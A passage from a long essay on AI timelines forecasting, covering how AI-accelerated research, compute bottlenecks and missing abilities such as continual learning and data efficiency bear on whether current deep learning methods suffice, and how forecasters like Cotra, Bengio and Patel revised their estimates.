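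Epoch AI's GATE also converts effective compute into a share of tasks automated, but its main purpose is to model how the extra output pays for more investment in AI. The AI Futures Model divides research into coding and research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. In this model, AI first speeds up coding, which lets researchers run more experiments. Once AI can do all the coding, most of the further acceleration comes from its improving research taste, which makes each experiment more valuable. In the *AI 2027* scenario, AI speeds up software progress 1.5-fold by early 2026, as Lifland recalls in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*.

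None of these models includes a discrete missing insight. Davidson says that in his framework AGI comes from improving and scaling up the current paradigm rather than discovering a new one. In GATE and the AI Futures Model, too, abilities rise smoothly as effective compute grows. A forecaster can still use their multipliers for the new-insight branch by assuming, for example, that AI can do at most 75% of research tasks without the insight. Davidson's formula would then multiply the hazard rate by at least 4 during the search.

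### The missing ability may be the one that finding insights requires

Borrowing a multiplier in this way assumes that AI speeds up the search for the missing insight as much as it speeds up other research. But the ability AI lacks might be the one people use to find insights. For example, a system that can't recognize promising ideas could write all the code for an experiment but be no help in deciding which experiment to run. In that case, the multiplier for finding the missing insight would be close to 1, even though the multiplier for routine improvements would be high.

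Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, offer a simple way to represent this. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach all of them, while AI can reach only a share λ near the bottom. If people search at rate r_H with a budget x_H, and AI at rate r_A with a budget x_A, the share of apples still on the tree is:

λ × e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ) × e^(−r_H x_H)

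The AI's budget appears only in the first term. AI clears the low apples quickly, and further spending on it then achieves almost nothing until developers release a system that can reach higher. Each new system therefore gives research a one-off jump instead of a lasting multiplier. Cunningham and Shetty estimated that agents in March 2026 could improve a well-optimised algorithm as much as a professional could in a week to a month, but running an agent twice would not double the gain. If the missing insight is a high apple, people find it no sooner than they would have without AI.

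This also means that an insight still missing after years of automated research is probably one that AI is bad at finding. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that the insight is within AI's reach, and agents then search thoroughly enough that they would have found 90% of such insights. If they don't find it, the chance falls to 13%.

However, the model leaves out the help that AI gives to researchers. Much of the work of finding an insight consists of writing code, running experiments and discarding ideas that don't work. If this work makes up half of a 20-year search and AI makes it five times as fast, the search takes 12 years even if AI contributes no ideas. If AI did that half instantly, the search would still take 10 years.

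The strength of the objection also depends on what is missing. Poor eyesight would hardly stop an AI from inventing a better vision system, but an AI with poor judgement about research might not be able to find out how to improve that judgement. Cunningham and Shetty's robots grow taller with each generation, but it is unclear whether they can grow tall enough without the missing insight.

### Has AI had ideas of the right kind?

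AI research provides some evidence for the objection. In the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, people cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.4 in under two years. One of their best ideas was Muon, a new way of calculating the updates to a network's weights. It saved 21% of the training time, and developers have since used it for models with a trillion parameters. The AI contributions that Cunningham and Shetty describe saved about 1%, by replacing slow loops with faster library calls or combining two operations on the chip. Even Muon counts only as a refinement in this debate, so AI's contributions were far from the kind of insight that may be missing.

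METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked for faster progress in public records up to August. Discoveries of security flaws had risen sharply, and AI had clearly contributed to mathematics. But METR found no clear acceleration across seven long-running efforts to improve algorithms, including the nanoGPT speedrun and the chess program Stockfish. Companies may be keeping their best discoveries secret. Anthropic also limits how much the public version of its model Fable 5 helps with developing frontier AI, so public contests may understate what AI can do for its developers.

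Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* suggests a reason for the difference. If AI can easily test its own work, it can keep correcting its mistakes, and models of early 2026 completed easily tested software projects that would take a person months. When the author had AI try to improve something in AI research that people had already optimised well, it made about as much progress as a strong professional would in several days to a little over a week. It mostly tried small tweaks, and was poor at finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue. The author thought that AI's taste and judgement were improving much more slowly than its other abilities, but also that a lot of AI progress comes from fairly uninteresting research, which fast workers with mediocre taste could greatly speed up.

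In July 2026 *The Epoch Brief* (2026) still described even the most impressive AI contributions to mathematics as applications of known techniques. AI had solved three of the 50 open problems in Epoch AI's benchmark. According to METR, in 2026 AI also helped settle three problems from older, well-known lists. One was the Jacobian conjecture in algebra, from Stephen Smale's 1998 list of eighteen mathematical problems for the next century. The mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude Fable found a counterexample, which shows that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. These results make it hard to argue that AI can find only easy results that people have overlooked, at least in mathematics.

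This should raise a forecaster's multiplier for conceptual work, though a new learning method is a different kind of discovery. The Jacobian conjecture is a precise statement, and checking a counterexample needs no experiments. Nobody has stated as precisely what a successor to deep learning must do, and a method that does well in small tests may fail when used to train a large model.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites some evidence about research judgement itself, from a comparison by Anthropic of decisions made by its models and by human researchers during AI research. Claude models released in 2025 did better than the researchers 50% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. Choosing a good next step in an existing project is much easier than inventing the transformer, but it is one of the skills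 that AI might lack according to the objection, and AI is getting better at it. A forecaster could reasonably use a multiplier for insights that is above 1 but well below the one for coding.

### Experiments need compute

Even an AI with excellent ideas would have to test them. Only about 10% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to final training runs, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, and most of the rest went to experiments. If AI provides a million extra researchers but no extra chips, most of them may have to wait for compute to run their experiments.

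By Davidson's formula, unlimited AI labour with a fixed amount of compute raises research output by a factor of at most 1/s², where s is the share of research input that compute provides. This limit is rough, and it relies on his best guess about substitution between tasks, which he chose for the whole economy. Another estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite puts researchers' salaries at around a third of the cost of training a model. If compute provides the other two thirds of research input, the limit is 2.25, close to the cap of 2 in the 20-year example.

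The result depends heavily on how easily additional research labour can make up for scarce compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Labour substituted well for compute in one version of their model, but not in the other, which accounts for the need for experiments to grow along with the largest models. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

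People who doubt that limited compute for experiments will hold back AI research can point to the optimizer Muon. Its inventors tested it on training runs that took about half an hour, and it later worked in models many thousands of times larger. An AI with better research taste would also waste fewer experiments. Compute isn't fixed either, since the world's total stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year.

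But some ideas show their value only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite research finding that algorithmic progress in the first stage of training was about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If the missing insight is one of these ideas, researchers may see little reason to pursue it after small experiments, and a cap of around 2 becomes more plausible.

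### How much AI has sped up research so far

Measurements in 2026 range from no visible speed-up to a factor of eight, depending on what people measure.

| Measure | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer per day at Anthropic, 2024 to mid-2026 | About 8-fold |
| Anthropic researchers' own estimates of their productivity, April 2026 | About 4-fold |
| Technical workers' own estimates in a METR survey, May 2026 | 1.4 to 2-fold |
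| Pace of AI progress at Anthropic compared with its past rate, October 2026 | About 2-fold |
| Public records for seven algorithmic problems, August 2026 | None clear |

The code figure comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Claude was writing 80% of the company's code by the time of that report, up from less than 5% before the company released its coding agent. More code does not mean proportionally more research, since people write code they would not have bothered with before. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions, the eightfold increase in code implies that coding agents make individual researchers more than twice as productive.

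METR's estimate for October is the most relevant to a forecast because it concerns progress rather than effort. If Anthropic was progressing twice as fast as before and AI was responsible for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2 times the old one, so AI multiplied the pace by about 1.7. This is close to the multiplier in the middle period of the 20-year example. But it applies to all of Anthropic's progress, most of which probably consists of refinements, and the multiplier for finding a new paradigm could be much lower.

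Whether the multiplier keeps growing depends partly on how strongly each improvement in AI feeds into the next. Cunningham and colleagues work out when progress would go on accelerating even if staff and compute stopped growing, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. They multiply three quantities, and the acceleration sustains itself if the product is more than 1:

- The growth of algorithmic efficiency for a given growth in research effort. Both had roughly tripled each year, so they use 1.
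- The gain in AI capabilities from more efficient algorithms. Making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.
- The increase in research effort for each extra point on that index.

The product exceeds 1 if each point raises research effort by more than about 15%. Between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8 in 2026, Claude gained 16 points. If researchers became four times as productive over the same period, as Anthropic's staff estimated, each point raised research effort by about 9%. The product is then about 0.6, so each improvement leads to a smaller one and the acceleration fades. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high. With a twofold gain, each point would raise effort by only about 4%. They also think the effect of each point is growing, so the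 acceleration could become self-sustaining later.

The missing insight can arrive early even if the acceleration is not self-sustaining, because any speedup shortens the search. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of the feedback in AI self-improvement with how quickly further progress gets harder, and shows that research can speed up a great deal without crossing the threshold at which improvements amplify one another.

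AI could instead improve rapidly at tasks with clear measures of success while remaining poor at major breakthroughs, which Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible. They add that such a system might stumble on a breakthrough, such as an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples, while trying to raise a benchmark score. In a METR note on the paper, Whitfill and Cunningham (2026) call the effect of AI capabilities on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain link. They don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming, and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

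### What a speed-up does to the tail

The table below uses the earlier mixture, whose branches have medians of 6 and 30 years. It applies the speeds from the 20-year example only to the new-insight branch, because forecasts for the other branch often already include help from AI.

| AI's help with the missing insight | Median, p = 80% | 90th percentile, p = 80% | Median, p = 50% | 90th percentile, p = 50% |
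|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6 years | 36 years | 12.2 years | 70 years |
| Speed capped at 2 | 7.2 years | 27 years | 9.9 years | 38 years |
| Speed rises to 5 | 7.0 years | 21 years | 8.4 years | 22 years |
| Even odds of no help or a rise to 5 | 7.3 years | 26 years | 9.6 years | 43 years |

Without help from AI, lowering p from 80% to 50% delays the 90th percentile by 34 years. If AI raises the research speed multiplier to 5, the same change delays it by little more than a year. An insight that would have taken people 30 years then takes about 10, which moves N(t) closer to S(t). Two forecasters who disagree completely about whether current methods are enough could therefore publish nearly the same dates.

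The last row allows for the possibility that AI lacks the very ability needed to find insights. Replacing the even odds with an average speed would wrongly shorten the forecast's long tail. With p at 50%, the 90th percentile would fall from 43 years to 29, because the average removes the cases in which people have to find the insight alone. Those cases make up about 93% of the probability that remains after 43 years. A forecaster who expects AI to speed up research greatly can therefore still have a long tail, but its length depends less on p than on the chance that AI can't help find the missing insight.

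## How evidence moved the estimates from GPT-3 to reasoning models

Between 2020 and the end of 2024, developers released GPT-3, ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the first reasoning models. Each release gave forecasters some evidence about whether current methods are enough, and Bayes' rule determines how far it should have moved p. The calculation is easiest with odds. A probability of 80% is the same as odds of 4 to 1, and the rule is:

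New odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if current methods are enough ÷ probability of the evidence if they are not)

If p starts at 80%, the odds are 4 to 1. Evidence that is twice as likely if current methods are enough as if they are not raises the odds to 8 to 1 and p to about 89%. Evidence that is half as likely lowers the odds to 2 to 1 and p to about 67%.

Progress that everyone expected moves p very little. Suppose the next model has a 90% chance of being much better if current methods are enough, and an 80% chance if they are not, because most doubters think the plateau is still some way off. A much better model would multiply the odds by 1.125, raising p from 80% to 82%. A disappointing model, which has a 10% chance if current methods are enough and a 20% chance if they are not, would halve the odds and lower p from 80% to 67%. The forecaster should therefore expect p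 to rise slightly most of the time and occasionally fall a lot.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed such predictable changes in a 2023 essay about AI risk. A forecaster can often predict the direction of the next change, but the average of the possible new probabilities, weighted by how likely each one is, has to equal the current probability. So nobody should think there is more than a 50% chance that their probability of something will ever double, or more than a 10% chance that it will rise tenfold. If a sceptic would raise p to 60% after seeing AI do a certain task, and thinks there is a 30% chance of that happening, their p should already be at least 18%.

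Carlsmith admitted that his gut feeling changed a good deal when he tried the newest language models, even though he had expected rapid improvement and so should not have been moved much by it. Some of the revisions after GPT-4 may also have come from people starting to take seriously what they already believed in principle.

### After GPT-3

Most people who changed their minds early did not give numerical estimates. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *On being wrong about AI* that he "updated, hard" during the pandemic, once he saw evidence that a revolution in generative AI was imminent. He later took a two-year position at OpenAI, while commenters on his blog told him that GPT-3 was no different from ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot. His update was about what language models would soon do. Many of his academic colleagues still expected them to plateau.

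*How I'm thinking about GPT-N* collects other reactions. It quotes a definition of the "strong scaling hypothesis", which holds that developers need only scale up one particular architecture, possibly an existing one, to get transformative AI. Few of the people it quotes went that far. Yudkowsky told its author that a later GPT model plus "a few other things" could be dangerous enough to threaten humanity's existence. In July 2021 Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who later joined Anthropic, wrote that "prosaic alignment", making AI safe when it is built with methods like today's, might be the only kind of alignment people get. That implies a higher p but doesn't indicate how much higher.

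### Cotra's 2022 update

In August 2022 Cotra raised her probability of TAI by 2036 from 15% to 35% and moved her median from about 2050 to about 2040. She also expressed the first change in odds:

(0.35 / 0.65) ÷ (0.15 / 0.85) = 3.05

In other words, what she had seen and worked out since 2020 was about three times as likely if TAI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't. Her probability of arrival by 2050 rose from 50% to 60%, which implies a factor of 1.5.

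These factors apply to dates, and very little of the change came from p. Deep learning had gone two years without stalling, but this only modestly raised her 80% probability that scaling up existing methods would be enough, and she gave no new figure. For illustration, if the chance of a stall within two years was 5% when the methods were enough and 20% when they were not, the absence of one would raise 80% to about 83%. Even raising p to 100% would not have produced her new date, since scaling up her early probabilities to match turns a 15% chance by 2036 into about 19%, well short of 35%.

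The largest part of the change came from a lower bar for TAI. In 2020 Cotra pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought it would be enough to automate most of AI research, since the resulting systems could then help automate everything else. If people needed ten years to work out how to train an AI scientist, and AI made their research ten times as fast, they would need only one year.

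This also made short-horizon training more plausible. She had expected training to require long examples mainly because she thought a transformative model would have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. She had seen little evidence that developers could train this ability cheaply, but she no longer thought the first transformative models would need it. Coding models that learned inefficiently could speed up AI research before models learned efficiently.

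The lower bar therefore changed both the date and the meaning of p. If efficient learning needs a new insight, current methods fail the 2020 test but can still pass the 2022 one, provided they can automate the research that finds the insight. A forecaster could keep p at 80% through this change while becoming more pessimistic about current methods. One reader doubted that current methods would pass even the easier 2022 test, arguing that coding models might find many small tweaks to existing designs, but that the search for a new learning algorithm is much less clearly defined.

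Cotra also added a hypothesis she called GPT-N, which covers the compute needed to scale a model that only predicts text to roughly the size of a brain. Such a model gets feedback about once a second, whereas her short-horizon range had a mean of about 32 subjective seconds. By her 2020 formula, GPT-N would take around 3 × 10^29 FLOP, compared with 10^31 for the short horizon. The hypothesis still allowed developers to refine the model with reinforcement learning, as long as this took far less data than the first stage of training. She thought this was the most likely way for the hypothesis to come true.

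Other changes concerned speed and cost. Her 2020 model had extended past trends in spending and research, but she now expected profitable AI to attract more investment and AI systems to start doing some of the research. She had also underestimated how much compute a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten. That error, which was unrelated to whether deep learning works, equaled about eight years of price declines at the rate she had assumed.

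Some evidence could move estimates in either direction, depending on the forecasting model used to interpret it. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla result showed that developers had been training language models on too little data for their size. Cotra treated this as evidence for later dates, because she had set the size of the model by comparison with the brain, and a model of that size now needed more data. A reader objected that a better training recipe can only help, since developers could still use the old one. Cotra's inference holds if TAI requires a network of a certain size, and the reader's holds if it requires a certain level of performance, however developers reach it.

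Fast progress on benchmarks was ambiguous in a different way. Cotra saw it as a reason to expect transformative AI somewhat sooner, because it had beaten forecasters' predictions. A reader replied that most of the surprise came from two benchmarks, one of mathematics problems and one of exam questions, where developers had combined fairly simple and mostly familiar techniques with enormous compute. The reader was arguing that automating human researchers would not speed up progress much, but large gains from familiar techniques are also what one would expect if current methods are enough.

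Cotra acknowledged possible biases in her new numbers. She suspected she was changing her mind too slowly, because a big revision would make her old view look unreasonable. She also noted that most of her friends expected TAI soon, and that for two years people had constantly told her that her dates were too late and hardly ever that they were too early.

In a later comment she gave a 25th percentile of 2028 and a median of 2031 or 2032. A reader worked out that her original model gave about 5% by 2028 and 9 to 11% by 2031 or 2032, so her probabilities had risen about fivefold. However, her later estimates were for a milestone substantially weaker than TAI, so part of the increase again came from the different milestone.

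### GPT-4

In 2023, Yoshua Bengio sharply shortened his estimate of the time until human-level AI. He recalled in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* that he had thought it was decades to centuries away and would probably require methods quite different from current ones. He had argued in his own papers that deep learning lacked some ingredient for deliberate reasoning. When ChatGPT came out, he looked for its failures and found them, but within a month or two he was more impressed than not. GPT-4 then reasoned noticeably better, probably with no fundamental change except more compute and more or better data. He became 90% confident that human-level AI was 5 to 20 years away.

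This evidence should move p a lot, because someone who thinks that better reasoning requires a missing ingredient would not expect reasoning to improve without one. But Bengio gave a second reason for the new date. He had spent over two years on a new way to train large neural networks that might close the gap in reasoning. His estimate therefore reflects both more confidence in existing methods and hope for a better one, so it could be right even if the methods behind GPT-4 are not enough.

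His earlier expectations show how much his estimate changed. In an interview from WNYC Studios, he said that most AI researchers had expected something like GPT-4's competence in perhaps 10 or 20 years and human-level intelligence in perhaps 50. If everything happened 10 to 20 years ahead of that schedule, human-level AI would still be 30 to 40 years away. To reach his estimate of 5 to 20 years, he must also have thought that less progress was needed than it had seemed, or that progress would be faster.

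Geoffrey Hinton arrived at the same range. According to TIME's *Yoshua Bengio*, he and Bengio reached very similar conclusions without talking to each other. But both were reacting to the same few models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two unrelated findings would be. Bengio's 2023 testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, adds that Yann LeCun had also revised his estimate. LeCun does not expect the first AGI to be a language model, so he could revise his estimate without becoming more confident in language models.

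Yudkowsky's change was closer to a revision of p. According to a reader's summary in the discussion of *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, he had earlier thought that current approaches would not scale to AGI, although the money going into the field might pay for one that did. After GPT-4 he said that the paradigm had gone a bit further, in some ways, than he had expected. In an interview with Lex Fridman, which a commenter transcribed under *Dangers of AI and the End of Human Civilization*, he said he had expected more discoveries like the transformer before a final one produced something clearly general. Instead, he said, OpenAI had probably kept GPT-3's architecture, used about 20 times as much compute, and got something that was perhaps just barely a general intelligence. He wanted to avoid repeating his mistake and thought GPT-5 might be less ambiguous, but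 he gave no probabilities for any of this.

Another commenter could not see why he had changed his mind. This commenter argued that a system trained to imitate people will keep approaching human ability but never exceed it, so a better GPT is no surprise. In terms of the odds formula, this means GPT-4 was equally likely whether or not current methods are enough, so p should not change. The reasoning is valid, but it also implies that the models' remaining failures don't support the hypothesis, since it is compatible with every improvement short of AGI. A third person in the discussion rejected the premise, arguing that a model that had learned the abilities of the best specialists in every field could combine them and surpass any one specialist.

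Some people moved the other way. One forum commenter said the past few months had made them more sympathetic to the view that language models would plateau, and doubted that AGI would come from systems that spend 99% of their compute on predicting the next word. They still thought other parts of deep learning, such as game-playing systems, were probably important steps towards human-like intelligence. This view lowers the probability that language models are enough, but leaves it fairly high for neural networks in general.

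Someone could doubt that language models would lead to TAI and still think it might arrive soon. *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, from 2023, rules out TAI for that year and probably for 2024, but treats later years as increasingly uncertain. It argues that the field had changed beyond recognition in the previous 10 or 20 years, so another 10 or 20 years would be enough for researchers to invent a new technique and scale it up.

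For people who expect a new technique to come before transformative AI, a year without one is a reason to expect later dates. A few months after Chinchilla, a forum writer who thought a shift as big as the transformer would come well before scaling alone reached human level said the most important development of the past year was that no such shift had happened. Cotra took the same progress without a major shift as confirmation that the existing approach was working. Early in 2024, another long-standing sceptic of language models reported later dates than before because developments that people with short timelines had hinted at had failed to appear, though the sceptic acknowledged that GPT-4 was only a year old.

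Some forecasters hardly changed their estimates. In *How did you update on AI safety in 2023?*, a forum user said their timelines were unchanged because the only ability of GPT-4 that had really surprised them was handling images as well as text.

| Forecaster | Are current methods enough? | When will advanced AI arrive? |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2022 | 80%, then modestly higher | Median of about 2050, then about 2040 |
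| Bengio, 2023 | No figure | Decades to centuries, then 5 to 20 years |
| Yudkowsky, 2023 | Doubtful, then less so | No figure |
| Sceptic of language models, 2024 | Still doubtful | Later than before, no figure |

None of these people gave both an old and a new figure for p. Even Patel's 70%, from December 2023, is a single estimate. The famous changes of 2022 and 2023 are therefore good evidence that forecasters came to expect AI sooner, but much weaker evidence about how much they raised p.

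### The pretraining slowdown and the first reasoning models

OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. In November, press reports described disappointing gains from larger runs of pretraining, the first and usually most expensive stage of training. OpenAI announced a stronger reasoning model, o3, in December.

Reports of a slowdown were weaker evidence against current methods than they seemed, because the usual scaling trends already imply that each equal improvement takes several times as much compute as the last. The slowdown is evidence against sufficiency only to the extent that models did worse than the trends predicted for the compute they used. If such a shortfall was half as likely when current methods are enough as when they aren't, a forecaster at 70% should have fallen to 54%. The median Metaculus probability that the first AGI will be based on deep learning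 stayed at 95% between October and mid-November. This is unsurprising, because a replacement for pretraining could easily be another kind of deep learning.

Reasoning models could raise p if they counted as a current method. Several earlier definitions included them, such as the 2020 forum post's "small variations" and Cotra's GPT-N. In 2022 Cotra also expected transformative AI to use techniques, such as search, that some people would not call pure deep learning. In a 2026 retrospective, Astral Codex Ten did not consider reasoning models a new paradigm, but noted a kink in the trend of time horizons around 2024. It doubted that this explained much of the error in Cotra's dates, because she had not been measuring time horizons and the effect was probably too small to show up on a scale of many orders of magnitude.

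One LessWrong writer saw reasoning models as the kind of shift Yudkowsky had predicted. Bengio's papers on what was missing for deliberate reasoning offer some support for this view.

The two readings should affect p differently. Before o1, a forecaster might have put p at 60% and thought reasoning models were twice as likely to succeed if current methods are enough as if they are not. If reasoning models count as current methods, their success raises p to 75%. If they are a new insight, the forecaster needs two estimates, one for the methods of early 2024 and one for those of December 2024. The forecaster has little reason to raise the first, because the success of an addition does not show that the earlier methods would have been enough without it. The second is at least as high as the first, and can rise sharply even if the forecaster has learned nothing about the older methods.

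It also matters whether the new models brought a single jump or a lasting speedup. Redwood Research reported in 2025 that METR's time horizon was doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 over the longer run. But the data also fitted a one-time bump when o3 came out, followed by growth near the old rate. Neither the growth in reinforcement learning nor several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's had produced a very large jump. A forecaster who expects AGI to need a few more ideas of this size should give more weight to a one-time bump, because each further gain of that kind would then have to wait for another idea.

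One forum writer did later give an estimate that explicitly includes these methods. If AGI arrives before 2035, the writer saw a 65% chance that the key paradigm will have been language models, including ones trained on long tasks with reinforcement learning. The writer's p was probably lower, because early arrival is evidence that no long search for an insight was necessary. In the earlier mixture, whose branches have medians of 6 and 30 years, TAI is 3.3 times as likely to arrive within ten years if current methods are enough as it is if they are not. Arrival within ten years would therefore raise a p of 36% to 65%.

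## The dispute over missing capabilities in 2025 and 2026

Until about 2024, people who doubted deep learning mostly argued about whether AGI would need a new paradigm. In 2025, many began to name specific abilities that models lacked and to ask how hard these would be to add. They most often named continual learning (keeping what one learns on the job), data efficiency (learning from few examples) and coming up with original ideas.

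At the end of 2023, Dwarkesh Patel gave a 30% chance that neither language models nor anything much like them would lead to AGI. According to TBPN Digest's *Dwarkesh Patel on AI acceleration, the missing ChatGPT moment for agents* (2025), in March 2025 he gave a 10 to 20% chance that AI would stagnate for fifty years or more, almost entirely because deep learning might be the wrong paradigm. The second estimate excludes cases in which deep learning is the wrong paradigm but researchers replace it within fifty years, so it may not be more optimistic than the first. If those cases made up half of all the cases in which deep learning is the wrong paradigm, the chance that it is wrong would be 20 to 40%, a range that includes the earlier 30%. By June 2025, his doubts had become more specific and concerned a particular ability.

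### Continual learning

A language model's weights normally stay fixed once training ends. During a conversation, the model can use anything in its context window, which is the text it can take into account at one time. Nothing from one conversation carries over to the next unless someone saves it and feeds it back in. By contrast, an employee six months into a job knows which clients complain and which shortcuts have failed without anyone having to write it down.

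Patel made this the centre of his case in June 2025, in the essay in which he also predicted a sharp drop in the yearly probability of AGI after 2030. He had spent more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to help produce his podcast. Their work was passable, but they didn't improve with practice as a human assistant would. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and leaving written instructions for the next one. He gave even odds that by 2028 AI could do a small business's taxes end to end, including chasing up missing receipts, and even odds that by 2032 it could learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. He forecast when AI would have these abilities, but did not say how likely existing methods were to produce them.

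In December he used the developers' own spending as evidence. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* describes a supply chain of companies building practice environments in which models learn to use a web browser or make financial models in Excel. He argued that this work is pointless if models will soon learn such things on the job, and that AGI is not close if they won't. But a developer might expect a human-like learner in 2029 and still want to sell a model that can use Excel in 2026. The spending suggests only that developers did not expect such a learner before the environments had paid for themselves.

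Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, gave much the same diagnosis when Patel interviewed him in October 2025. "You can't just tell them something and they'll remember it," he said of current agents. He thought it would take about a decade to fix this and their other shortcomings.

The same month, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published *A Definition of AGI*, which defines AGI as AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper scores models on ten abilities, each worth 10 points. The list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from decades of human test results.

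| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving knowledge accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total rose by 30 points in the 29 months between the two releases. At that pace the remaining 43 points would take about three and a half years, until early 2029. But the score for storing memories stayed at zero, so there is no trend to extrapolate. Because each ability counts equally, a model could score 90 points while remembering nothing from one day to the next, which Hendrycks and colleagues compare to amnesia. They add that long context windows partly hide the problem, because a user can paste months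 of records into every conversation.

The scores show which abilities models have, but not whether current methods can supply the rest. Adam Khoja, who co-wrote the paper, addressed that question in an article with Laura Hiscott. They thought ordinary research and engineering would close most of the gaps, but expected continual learning to require a breakthrough.

Models improved greatly in 2026, but Patel did not think they had closed this gap. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), recorded in November, he said that GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems but could not work as his video editor, and that AI was still worse than people at almost everything.

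Figures from inside AI companies give some support to this. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the length of tasks AI can do, as implied by benchmark scores, with the length OpenAI and Google found in their own research work. At 80% reliability, the benchmark-based estimate was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations had predicted. An inability to learn on the job would produce such a gap, because real work depends on context that people pick up over months. Vague instructions or work whose quality is hard to check would also produce one, and the comparison can't separate these causes.

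Some researchers are trying to close the gap by extending existing training. Noeri, a start-up that has raised $110 million, is building models that keep learning after release, and its researchers report that a model can act as its own teacher and learn from its mistakes. If that is enough, most people would probably call it a refinement of current methods, since the model would still be a neural network that trains for longer. But if models trained this way forget old skills as they learn new ones, a long-standing problem with neural networks, closing the gap may require a more fundamental change.

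### Data efficiency

A child hears something like 100 million words by the early teens. Developers train leading language models on about ten trillion or more, roughly 100,000 times as many. In some ways this comparison exaggerates how much more efficiently people learn, because the child can also see and touch things and has a brain that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years, and because the model learns far more facts. But people also learn a new card game in minutes, and most learn to drive in a few dozen hours.

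Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, regards this as a fundamental problem. He told Patel in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He thought the field was moving from an age of scaling back to an age of research, and he did not believe that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform what models could do. He expected a system that learns as well as a person in 5 to 20 years. He gave no probability that current methods are enough, but his remarks imply a low one.

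In December 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo considered data efficiency and online learning (another name for continual learning) the two plausible limits on the current paradigm. The two abilities overlap, but a model could have either one alone. A model that updated its weights every night but needed a thousand examples of a mistake to correct it would learn continually, but too slowly to be a good employee. Models can already pick up a new rule from one example in a conversation, but they lose it when the conversation ends.

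Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured some of the progress that might bear on this gap. They took a published training recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on combinations of recipes and collections, and tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With a budget of 10^19 FLOP, better data cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7.

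Most of the gains, as Patel later explained, came from filtering text more carefully and generating synthetic text. These methods improve the data but do not make the model a better learner. They help when a developer has the whole internet to choose from, but do little for a model that has to learn an office's procedures from the only three examples that exist.

If the 100,000-fold gap in words shrank as fast as these compute requirements did, closing it would take about 53 years at the pace of the recipes alone. It would take about 18 years if the gains from data also counted and the two factors multiplied. The difference shows how much an extrapolation can depend on what is measured. Neither figure is a forecast, because saving compute is different from needing fewer examples, and the training runs used less than a ten-thousandth of GPT-3's compute.

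Kokotajlo expects AI to solve the problem. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a discussion from 27 November, he said that data inefficiency and other limitations would "melt away relatively quickly" once AI had automated AI research. Similarly, in the *AI 2027* scenario, the gap in learning efficiency is closing rapidly in September 2027, when thousands of copies of an AI that knows both neuroscience and machine learning are already doing the research.

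On this view, AGI could arrive within a year or two even if today's methods cannot produce it directly, as long as they can automate the research that would fix how they learn.

Patel suggested measuring data efficiency by how quickly AI masters a video game it has never seen. Cotra had used nearly the same task in 2020 to try out her compute formula. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind who took the other side in the November discussion, expects AI to be able to beat any game on the online shop Steam by 2027. Such a result would be strong evidence of data efficiency if the AI needed only an afternoon of practice, rather than thousands of hours.

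### Original ideas

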